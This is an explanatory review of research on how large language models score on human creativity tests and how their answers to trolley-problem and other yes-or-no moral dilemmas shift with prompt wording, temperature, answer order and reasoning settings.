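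*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, published by Bellemare-Pépin, Lespinasse and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026, is the largest comparison on the word test, with more than 100,000 human participants. Some models but not others beat the human average. The Brighter Side of News reported in *Artificial intelligence can now beat average humans in creativity, study finds* that the most creative half of people scored higher than every model, and the top tenth did so by a wider margin. Olson, a co-author, told the University of Toronto in *AI more creative than most* that "there's a big chunk of people that can outperform them on this task".

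If scores follow a bell curve, a model could beat three people in four and still score below the average of "the most creative half", which lies at about the 79th percentile of everyone. Selecting people by their scores also raises their average, so a fair comparison would select the best half of the model's answers too.

Selection matters even more when a researcher keeps only the best of several attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. The table applies these figures to the GPT-4 scores from Hubert and colleagues (mean 84.56, standard deviation 3.05) and to the human reference sample in *CreativityNeuro*.

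| Lists of words | Expected best score, GPT-4 | Expected best score, people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 | 78.3 |
| 10 | 89.3 | 88.6 |
| 100 | 92.2 | 95.1 |

GPT-4 leads on single lists because its mean score is higher, but people lead when the best of 100 lists from each is compared, because their scores are more than twice as spread out. That lead would shrink if human scores thin out at the top faster than a bell curve does. GPT-4's average score would beat about 83% of individual people, and the best of ten GPT-4 lists would beat about 95%. The second figure is relevant to a user who asks for ten attempts and can recognise the best one, but it is an unfair comparison with people who had one attempt.

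*A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* also found that people surpassed models at the upper end of the word test, and that models were no more creative than people on average. Across divergent-thinking tests in general, Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) found in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* that models beat the human average in most independent comparisons, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. Differences in method probably explain some of that range, and *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) gives the same explanation for the contradictory findings in this field.

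### Original answers that resemble one another

All the scores so far rate each list separately. If every model wrote the same creative list, each would score highly, but a user who consulted ten models would get nothing new from the other nine.

In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) measured both the originality of individual answers and how varied the answers were as a group. They gave 102 people and 22 models the uses test, the word test and a third test, Forward Flow, in which participants write a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the word before. The statistical comparison used seven of the models, each from a different company, so that similarities between models from the same company would not make the models look more alike.

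The preprint *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) measured group diversity by joining everything a respondent wrote for one question into a single text and converting it into a vector. It then calculated 1 minus the cosine between the vectors for each pair of respondents, so 0 means that two texts have the same meaning and higher values mean that they differ more. These are the averages.

| Test | Individual originality, models | Individual originality, people | Group diversity, models | Group diversity, people |
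|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |

The models were slightly more original than people on two of the three tests and much less diverse on all of them. The p-values for diversity, as small as 10⁻⁸⁰ on the uses test, exaggerate the certainty. Each person appears in 101 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, just as repeated calls to one model are not separate participants. But the gap on that test is still large, at more than two standard deviations.

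Some of the gap came from the form of the answers. The first prompt for the uses test included sample phrases such as "fly a kite", and the models wrote longer answers than people did. Without the samples, the diversity of the models' answers rose from 0.427 to 0.459. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers from both groups, the models scored 0.708 and people 0.850, about half the earlier gap.

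Instructions to be creative helped less. Telling the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the highest score raised their diversity to 0.576. Even telling them to be bland and unoriginal raised it, to 0.492.

More recent models may be even more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the uses test to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, all at a temperature of 1. Among models that different companies released around the same time, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On 100 everyday open-ended requests, the distance fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues did not test whether answer length contributed to the trend, and Wenger and Kenett's results suggest it could have.

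### What a higher temperature changes

Raising the temperature makes answers more varied, but its effect on an individual score depends on the model. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the word test when it always chose the most probable token. That figure therefore describes a single list rather than an average over many. Random sampling and a higher temperature raised the other models' scores but made their results less stable.

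A higher score on the word test does not necessarily mean better ideas. The score depends only on how far apart the words are, and a program that picks nouns at random from a dictionary will also tend to pick unrelated words. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) therefore uses such a program as a baseline. Raising the temperature makes a model's choices somewhat more random.

The starting temperature makes a large difference to group diversity. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how much of the range of human answers a model reaches. They counted a human answer as covered if at least one of the model's answers came within a set distance of it in meaning. For comparison, they measured how many of the same answers a second human sample of equal size covered. They tested five open-weight models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

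| Source of the answers | Human answers covered, uses test | Human answers covered, word test |
|---|---|---|
| Models at temperature 0.3 | 21% | 22% |
| Models at temperature 1 | 50% | 55% |
| Second human sample | 89% | 89% |

On both tests, coverage more than doubled between the two temperatures, so a study run at 0.3 would greatly overstate how narrow these models are. Most of the added variety made sense. At a temperature of 1, 92% of the models' answers to the uses test were close to at least one human answer, compared with 90% of those in the second human sample. The models still missed many of the more unusual human answers.

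Raising the temperature above 1 seems to add much less variety. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising it from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23, while people's ideas covered 28. At a temperature of 2, the output was often too garbled to categorise. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that Wenger and Kenett's models gave more varied answers as the temperature rose, but soon produced gibberish that no longer answered the question.

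OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, one of the models in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, has no temperature setting, so anyone who wants more varied answers from it has to change the prompt.

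## The trolley problem: one prompt against four

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) used one prompt for each of two moral dilemmas in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* and concluded that ChatGPT was becoming more utilitarian as its reasoning improved. When another researcher tried other wordings, one result disappeared and the other changed greatly in size.

### Two dilemmas and a theory about people

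In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Pulling a lever would divert it to a side track, where it would kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian judges actions by their consequences and would normally sacrifice one to save five in both cases. Deontological theories hold that some actions are wrong whatever their consequences, and using a man's body to stop a trolley is a standard example. Researchers usually label "yes" to the sacrifice as the utilitarian answer and "no" as the deontological one.

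The numbers of deaths are the same in both dilemmas, but people answer them differently. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 website visitors. On average across countries, 81% would divert the trolley and 51% would push the man. The visitors chose to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men. In Many Labs 2, 17% of participants found pushing the man permissible, so the human benchmark also depends on the sample and the question.

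Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed an influential explanation in 2001. They argued that the thought of pushing someone provokes a quick emotional objection, while slower deliberation favours saving more lives. If they are right, people who deliberate more should give more utilitarian answers.

The evidence for that prediction is weak. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Experimenters either encouraged deliberation, for example by telling people to think carefully, or hindered it with methods such as time pressure or a memory task. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the predicted direction (p = .057) but fell to −0.02 after a correction for unpublished studies. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, also found the evidence much less consistent than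 the usual citations suggest.

A "yes" is also poor evidence of utilitarian reasoning. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) note in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that an even split between "yes" and "no" could come from people answering at random. Kahane argued in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that people need little deliberation to work out that five lives are more than one. Any extra effort more likely goes into weighing competing moral rules.

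### The claim about reasoning models

Two of the 2025 study's three researchers had tested ChatGPT before. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) describe asking ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed these answers to people, and in the footbridge dilemma the majority judgement changed with the advice. Because they varied the wording and started a new conversation each time, the contradictions could have come from either the wording or sampling.

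In their 2025 study, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a "reasoning" model that OpenAI had trained to work through a problem before answering. They began the prompt for the first dilemma with "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and then told the model to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt had the same form. They sent each prompt to each model 1,000 times through the API, at default settings.

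GPT-4o answered yes to the trolley problem in 41.5% of calls, and o1-mini did in 99.2%. For the footbridge dilemma, the rates were 0% and 40.1%. Pfeffer and colleagues called these differences "clear evidence" of a shift in ethical stance and suggested that smarter models might be more susceptible to "moral arithmetic".

The researchers acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts and had tested only one company's models. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because GPT-4o and o1-mini may differ in other ways, including their safety training.

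### Four models and four wordings

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the study with the same prompts and default settings. He used the same GPT-4o snapshot, but OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he replaced it with two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. He also added GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model without the reasoning step. On 5 March 2026, he sent each prompt 1,000 times to each model.

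The reasoning models again gave a yes answer to pulling the lever more often (100% for o3-mini and 87.2% for o3) than GPT-4o did (30.3%). But GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning step, gave a yes answer in 99.2% of calls.

On 14 March, Himmelreich sent four wordings of the prompt to each model 100 times. He kept the original prompt and wrote three others. The "reversed" version asked for "No or Yes". The "described" version set out the situation in full, whereas the original only named it. The "neutral" version asked whether it is morally permissible to pull the lever. The table shows how often each model said yes.

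| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Reversed | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Neutral | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

With the described and neutral wordings, the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappears. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o's willingness to sacrifice one person is either 67 percentage points below or 19 points above the 81% for people in the study by Awad and colleagues.

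The original figure of 41.5% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points if the 1,000 calls are independent. If the four wordings are treated as the sample instead, GPT-4o's average "yes" rate is 57%, with a standard error of about 25 points. Four hand-picked wordings are not a random sample, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it is enough to show that the original study could not estimate a general "yes" rate for GPT-4o. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that evaluations across the field tend to use one set-up and treat the verdict as a property of the model, as the original study did.

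Himmelreich did not preregister his study. That matters little for a difference of 85 points, because the margin of error for 100 calls is about 10 points. It would matter more if he had tried many wordings and published only the most striking results, but he tried seven for the trolley problem and gives the results for all of them in the supplement to his paper.

One of those additional results weakens part of Himmelreich's argument. He asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and offered two answers, "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever". GPT-4o-mini still answered yes 91% of the time, although "yes" now meant not pulling the lever. Both reasoning models switched to "no" in nearly all the calls where they gave a clear answer. GPT-4o-mini's 99% on the original prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model without reasoning tends to choose pulling the lever. It may instead reflect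 a bias towards the word "yes" or towards the first option. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses further wordings to separate these two possibilities. Himmelreich mentions the problem in a footnote but still counts GPT-4o-mini as a counterexample to the original claim. The GPT-4o results are stronger evidence against that claim.

### Why GPT-4o often did not answer

Most of GPT-4o's replies to the original wording on 14 March were neither "yes" nor "no". Of the 100 replies, 14 were "yes", 17 were "no", 21 were refusals and 48 discussed the dilemma without choosing.

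Himmelreich attributes the non-answers to the wording "Should I", which asks for personal advice and so triggers the model's safety training. On this account, the non-answers concealed a preference for pulling the lever. Pfeffer and colleagues had instead compared GPT-4o's mixture of yes, no and evasive answers to the spread of opinion among people, and suggested that an evasive answer might acknowledge ethical ambiguity, though they attributed the outright refusals to content restrictions.

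Some of Himmelreich's data do not fit his explanation. The described wording also asks "Should I pull the lever?", yet GPT-4o said yes every time. In another version, he asked "Should you pull the lever?" The refusals disappeared and only 3% of the replies were evasive, but 59% were "no" and 38% were "yes". If GPT-4o firmly preferred pulling the lever, that preference should have appeared here too.

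GPT-4o's non-answers may be partly due to missing information. Several replies that Himmelreich quotes contain requests for more details or questions about which version of the problem the user meant. The described wording supplies those details. However, according to the prompt texts in the supplement, the described and neutral wordings also leave out the request for the number of deaths, so each differs from the original in more than the feature it was meant to test. Himmelreich showed that the non-answers depend on the wording, but he did not establish which words cause them.

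He also calls the wordings "semantically equivalent", which is doubtful for the neutral one. A person can consistently think that pulling the lever is permissible and still not advise someone to do it. He uses "neutral" for a question that does not depend on who acts, and says that the label does not make the wording more authoritative. The original wording also has a reasonable purpose, since Pfeffer and colleagues wanted to imitate a user seeking advice. Such a user would often have received no clear answer from GPT-4o in March 2026, whatever the model said about permissibility.

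### What survived on the footbridge

The footbridge results support the original claim better, though less clearly than Pfeffer and colleagues reported. This table shows how often each model approved of pushing the man, with the refusal rate in brackets where it was above 5%.

| Model | Original | Reversed | Described | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
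| o3-mini | 2% (86%) | 2% (52%) | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 5% (55%) | 6% (28%) | 43% (30%) | 9% |

With the described wording, the two reasoning models often approved of pushing the man and the other two never did, which matches the pattern Pfeffer and colleagues had reported. With the original wording, o3-mini mostly refused to answer, and its "yes" rate was 3.4% in the 1,000 calls of 5 March, compared with 40.1% for o1-mini. Since o1-mini was no longer available, nobody can tell how much of that drop comes from the change of model.

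Under the neutral wording, GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, said yes most often, while o3, a reasoning model, said no in 88% of calls. The answers therefore did not split between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning models tend to give more utilitarian answers on this dilemma, with GPT-4o-mini as an exception. There were only two models of each kind, so one exception is a large share of the evidence.

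All of these models come from OpenAI, and none of the comparisons tests the same model with reasoning on and off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) makes that comparison for five models from different companies, giving each one 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off (or at its minimum) and on. The verdict changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. No model became significantly more likely to call its own reasoning utilitarian, and all five judged pulling the lever permissible.

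This is a cleaner test of whether reasoning makes models utilitarian, but it covers only light reasoning. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Madur also found that the models gave the same verdict on both versions of a scenario in at least nine of ten reworded pairs. Newer models may be more stable than GPT-4o, though ten pairs are few and Madur may have changed the wording less than Himmelreich did.

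### How to count a non-answer

On the footbridge dilemma, o1-mini's share of "yes" answers is 40% if researchers keep non-answers in the total, 60% if they leave out the refusals and 67% if they count only clear answers. Pfeffer and colleagues gave the complete breakdown in a table but left refusals out of their graph.

Leaving out refusals is harmless only if the model would otherwise have answered "yes" and "no" in the same proportions as when it did answer. Himmelreich's results for o3-mini suggest that this is a bad assumption. When he reversed the answer order in the footbridge prompt, refusals fell from 86% to 52% and "no" rose from 12% to 46%, while "yes" stayed at 2%. But when he described the situation in full, refusals fell to zero and "yes" rose to 71%. The refusals to the original prompt therefore don't indicate how o3-mini would otherwise have answered.

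The line between an evasive answer and a refusal is also partly a matter of judgement. On 5 March, 299 of GPT-4o's 1,000 replies to the trolley prompt opened with an apology or a refusal and then discussed the dilemma. Himmelreich, following Pfeffer and colleagues, counted these as evasive, which put refusals at 13.7%. Counting them as refusals would have raised that figure to 43.6%. The shares of "yes" and "no" were the same either way.

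Himmelreich argues that researchers should distinguish safety behaviour from moral judgement. The distinction makes sense when a filter blocks a prompt or a model gives a stock apology. But a person who declines to say whether a stranger should die may be expressing a moral view, and some models reply in the same way. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, an automatic rule marked 121 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's replies as refusals, but in 118 of them the model had engaged with the question and declined to put a moral matter on a numerical scale.

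Models also give different reasons for refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified refusals of requests on subjects such as violent crime. Across all the models, 70% of the refusals cited ethics, but 92% of GPT-4o's gave no reason, so a bare refusal from GPT-4o is weak evidence of a moral position. Its longer replies to the trolley problem are harder to classify, because many mention ethical complexity and also ask for more information.

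Forcing a choice does not solve the problem. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 dilemmas, and human coders then read a sample of the full responses. Scoring only agreement and disagreement overstated real endorsement by 38%. In 13% of the human-coded responses, the model's reasoning contradicted its stated decision. When a language model did the coding instead, it tended to record abstentions as verdicts.

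### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich had not planned to study change over time, but he noticed it because he sent the original trolley prompt to the same GPT-4o snapshot on both dates.

| Data | Yes | No | Evasive | Refusal | "Yes" among clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeffer and colleagues | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% | 57% |
| Himmelreich, 5 March 2026 | 30.3% | 20.7% | 35.3% | 13.7% | 59% |
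| Himmelreich, 14 March 2026 | 14% | 17% | 48% | 21% | 45% |

The drop between the two dates in March is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate had still been 30.3%, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 100 independent calls would contain 14 or fewer "yes" answers. Himmelreich also ran the reversed wording on 14 March, and it gave 14% as well. The other three models barely changed on this prompt.

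Most of the change is in the non-answers, which rose from 28% in the original study to 49% on 5 March and 69% on 14 March. Among clear answers, the share of "yes" was almost the same in the original study and on 5 March. The share was 45% on 14 March, but there were only 31 clear answers that day, so this is consistent with no change. GPT-4o seems to have become less likely to give a clear answer, but there is little sign that its choice between the two actions changed.

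Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters but cannot rule out other changes in the serving layer. With each response, OpenAI's API returns a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration, but he did not record it. The drop does not explain the differences between wordings, because he collected the results for all four wordings on 14 March.

He recommends that researchers test several wordings, collect data on more than one date, record the system fingerprint and use dated snapshots instead of aliases. He also recommends that they analyse non-answers and distinguish safety behaviour from moral judgement. Testing more wordings need not take many calls. His comparison of the four wordings used 400 calls per model for each dilemma, fewer than half as many as Pfeffer and colleagues used for one wording.

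## Yes-or-no moral questions: separating the judgement from the form of the question

In Himmelreich's study, GPT-4o-mini nearly always answered "yes" to the trolley question, even when he reworded it so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the chatbots they tested leaned towards "no", even when the question was reversed. The chatbots also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. A yes-or-no answer can therefore reflect both a moral judgement and a reaction to the form of the question, and asking only one version of the question cannot separate the two.

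### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. A second study had 474 participants. A third had 491 and used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts.

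Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing.

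A bias towards "no" can look like omission bias. Suppose someone on an important call learns that their roommate has a serious problem. A researcher can ask "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call?" A respondent biased only towards inaction answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, staying on the call both times. A respondent biased only towards the answer "no" gives it to both questions, which means staying in the first version and leaving in the second. A researcher who asks only the first question cannot tell these respondents apart.

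Cheung and colleagues asked questions in both directions. 404 Media reports that in the Reddit scenarios, the yes-no difference averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was an exception to the models' general preference for "no".

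The fourth study looked for the origin of both biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to continue text, one trained further as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases, so Cheung and colleagues concluded that chatbot training probably causes them. The evidence comes from one family of models, and it does not show what in the question the chatbot version was responding to.

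### Why reversing the question does not identify the cause

A researcher might use the prompt "Do you approve of this action? Answer only with yes or no." and then replace "approve" with "oppose". Someone who approves of the action now has to switch from affirming what the question proposes to rejecting it and, at the same time, from answering "yes" to answering "no" and from choosing the first option printed to choosing the second.

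A model that answers "no" both times may therefore tend to reject whatever the question proposes, to produce the word "no" or to pick the last option. The two answers fit all three explanations equally well, but changing the format could help distinguish them. If the prompt listed "no" first, a tendency to pick the last option would favour "yes". A tendency to produce the word "no" might disappear if the model answered with letters.

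Haonan Huang of Princeton University designed *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) to separate these possibilities. The study used 20 dilemmas based on the materials of Cheung and colleagues and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Most models ran at more than one reasoning setting, which made 23 configurations. Huang collected 1,353,104 answers at a temperature of 1, each in a new conversation. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas, because several Claude configurations refused to answer the other two, which were about a vet.

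Huang calculated the uncertainty by resampling dilemmas, not calls, so the intervals treat the data as at most 18 independent units.

### A score for the stance and a score for the form

Each dilemma offers two courses of action, one that follows from weighing costs and benefits and another that follows a moral rule. In the main comparison, the question asks about the cost-benefit course. Huang defines p₊ as the share of answers that support this course when "yes" supports it, as in "Do you approve?", and p₋ as the share that support it when "no" does, as in "Do you oppose?" Two scores follow:

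stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

form effect: b = p₊ − p₋

Both scores run from −1 to +1. A stance of +1 means the model always supports the course of action under both versions of the question, and −1 means it never supports it under either. A form effect of 0 means the model supports the course of action equally often under both versions. A negative form effect means the model leans towards "no", and a positive one means it leans towards "yes".

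Suppose a model answers "yes" to "approve" 30% of the time and "yes" to "oppose" 20% of the time. Then p₊ is 0.30. The other 80% of answers to "oppose" are "no", which supports the course, so p₋ is 0.80. The stance is 0.30 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.10, which corresponds to average support of 55% across the two questions. The form effect is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50. A researcher who asked only the first question would report that the model rejects the course by 70% to 30%, while one who asked only the second would report that it supports the course by 80% to 20%.

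There is a quicker way to get both scores. The stance is the "yes" rate for "approve" minus the "yes" rate for "oppose" (30% − 20%). The form effect is the sum of the two "yes" rates minus 100% (30% + 20% − 100%).

The 55% is the model's underlying level of support only if the form of the question lowers support in one version by as much as it raises it in the other. If the word "oppose" distorts the answers more than "approve" does, the true level is not 55%, and readers cannot tell this from the two percentages alone.

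### Reversing the order and replacing the words

To isolate the effect of position, Huang asked each question with both "yes or no" and "no or yes". Averaging the form effect over the two orders cancels any preference for the first or last option. This average still combines the effect of the answer word with the effect of the verdict. The effect of position is half the difference between the form effects in the two orders. In the usual order, with "yes" first, the total form effect is the average plus the effect of position.

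Another set of prompts replaced the answer words with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Huang reversed the verb, the meaning of the letters and their printed order, which gives eight combinations. Averaging over the letters' meanings and their order cancels a preference for "A" or for the first option. If the model still answers yes too often to both "approve" and "oppose", Huang calls this verdict attachment.

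Labels need this treatment because they can affect answers too. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

The table shows Huang's results for the eight models run with reasoning switched off. The word and position columns add up to the form effect, apart from rounding.

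| Model | Form effect, "yes" first | Part from the word | Part from position | Verdict attachment, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
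| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's form effect of −0.91 means that its average "yes" rates for "approve" and "oppose" add up to 9%, so it answered "no" to almost every question. Most of this effect came from the word "no" itself, and the rest from a tendency to choose the last option. The scoring program could read only 81% of Sonnet 4.5's answers to these questions, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

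For Haiku 4.5, the order of the options mattered almost as much as the word. Based on its figures, listing "no" first would shrink the form effect from −0.74 to about −0.07, because the effects of word and order would then nearly cancel. A researcher who used that order would have found almost no bias.

GPT-5.6-Luna's results show how a balanced pair of questions can miss a problem. Its form effect with "yes" and "no" was close to zero, but its verdict attachment was +0.42 with letters as labels, +0.38 with numerals and +0.39 with plus and minus signs. Together with its stance on the same prompts, the result for letters means that it chose the letter for "yes" about 57% of the time when asked whether it approved and about 85% of the time when asked whether it opposed. The form effect with "yes" and "no" may be close to zero because a pull towards affirming and a pull towards the word "no"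 cancel out.

### Could "no" to both questions be a consistent answer?

A person with no opinion can consistently answer "no" to both "approve" and "oppose", so a form effect of −0.91 might come from a neutral respondent. Huang accepts that yes-or-no answers cannot fully rule out neutrality, but gives evidence against it. If Sonnet 4.5 were neutral, it should also have chosen the letter for "no" under both verbs, which would have produced a strongly negative verdict attachment. The figure was +0.04, although only 11 dilemmas had enough usable answers. Sonnet 4.5 instead leaned towards one of the two letters, whichever answer that letter stood for. Models also nearly always chose a course of action when they could answer in their own words.

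Luna's +0.42 has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the wording of the question. Huang repeated the test on three models, replacing the single-verb change with a pair of full questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues, each asking about one of the two possible actions. Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.13 with letters, +0.13 with plus and minus signs and +0.07 with numerals, none significantly different from zero. Its pull towards the word "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29. The +0.42 therefore describes how Luna reacts to "approve" and "oppose", and is not evidence of a general tendency to agree. Huang's abstract reports the number without this limit, which appears in the supplement.

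Using letters also does not remove "yes" and "no" from the prompt completely, since the prompt still has to explain which letter stands for "yes". Part of what Huang attributes to the verdict could be a reaction to that explanation.

The full questions made the bias larger in the two Claude models in this test. Haiku's form effect went from −0.74 to −0.94 and Sonnet 4.5's from −0.91 to −0.96. This supports the finding by Cheung and colleagues that chatbots can lean towards "no", but also means the size of the bias depends on how the researcher reverses the question.

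### Newer models and longer reasoning

Newer models were not consistently less biased. Sonnet 4.6 had a much smaller form effect than Sonnet 4.5, but Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes" and had a verdict attachment of +0.26, while Opus 5 leaned towards "no" again. Luna, one of the most recent models in the study, had the largest verdict attachment. After a correction for the number of tests, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one measurable effect of form. Since the effects differ in kind and direction, researchers cannot correct a single "yes" rate by subtracting a standard amount.

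Reasoning reduced the form effect from −0.91 to −0.22 for Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 for Opus 5. For GPT-5.4-mini, the effect grew from +0.01 to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. Luna's form effect stayed near −0.08 at every reasoning setting, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. The ordinary pair of questions would not have shown this improvement.

The requested reasoning setting is a poor guide to how much a model reasoned. Sonnet 4.6 at low effort used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls. When Huang allowed it up to 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. A study that reports only the requested setting could attribute a result to reasoning when the model did hardly any.

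### Ratings and free text

Huang used two other kinds of answer to check the stance. For the graded ratings, Huang asked each model how morally acceptable each of the two courses of action in a dilemma was, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. The model's stance was the difference between its two ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. Huang averaged this over 24 versions of the prompt, which varied the length and direction of the scale, the key phrase and the course being rated.

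Ratings also depend on the form of the question. A configuration's stance on a dilemma typically had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.21 across the versions. In the median configuration, about 90% of that variation came from the form of the question and only about 10% from random differences between repeated calls. In 40% of cases, a model gave the same rating on every call with the same prompt, even at a temperature of 1.

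For the free-text answers, the models had to say in their own words what they would do, without using "yes", "no" or a letter. Language models from two families then classified each answer as choosing one course of action, choosing the other, or making no clear choice. They classified 23,035 answers from 21 of the 23 configurations. Both classifiers found a clear choice in 97.5% of the answers, and they agreed on 99.3% overall. In all 159 disagreements, one classifier found a clear choice and the other did not.

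Huang classified 120 difficult cases without seeing the labels, and the same boundary caused disagreement. Huang agreed with one classifier in 88% of cases and with the other in 78% on whether the answer contained a choice. Asking for free text removes the bias towards the words "yes" and "no", but someone still has to decide what counts as a non-answer.

Dilemmas that drew more support for the cost-benefit course in free text generally also drew more in graded ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. The correlation between free text and the balanced yes-or-no stance was also 0.87. The three methods have different weaknesses, so their similar patterns suggest that they measure something beyond the form of the question. But the correlations would be the same even if free text raised support by ten percentage points on every dilemma, so they can't show whether the level of support is right,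 which matters when a study compares a model's percentage with a human one.

### Close dilemmas show the largest effects

The form of the question mattered most on dilemmas where a model was almost evenly divided. Huang describes this with a curve that predicts support for the cost-benefit course under each version of the question:

p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

Here θ is the stance from the graded ratings, m is the shift caused by the question's form, and s describes how gradually support changes as the stance changes. A small s means that even a weak stance produces nearly unanimous answers.

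Huang estimated m at about −0.11 and s at about 0.20 for the effect of the answer word on Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning. On a balanced dilemma, where θ is 0, the formulas give 37% support under "approve" and 63% under "oppose", a difference of 26 or 27 points. On a dilemma where θ is 0.8, they give 97% and 99%. The shift m is the same in both cases, but it has little effect on the second dilemma because support is already close to 100%.

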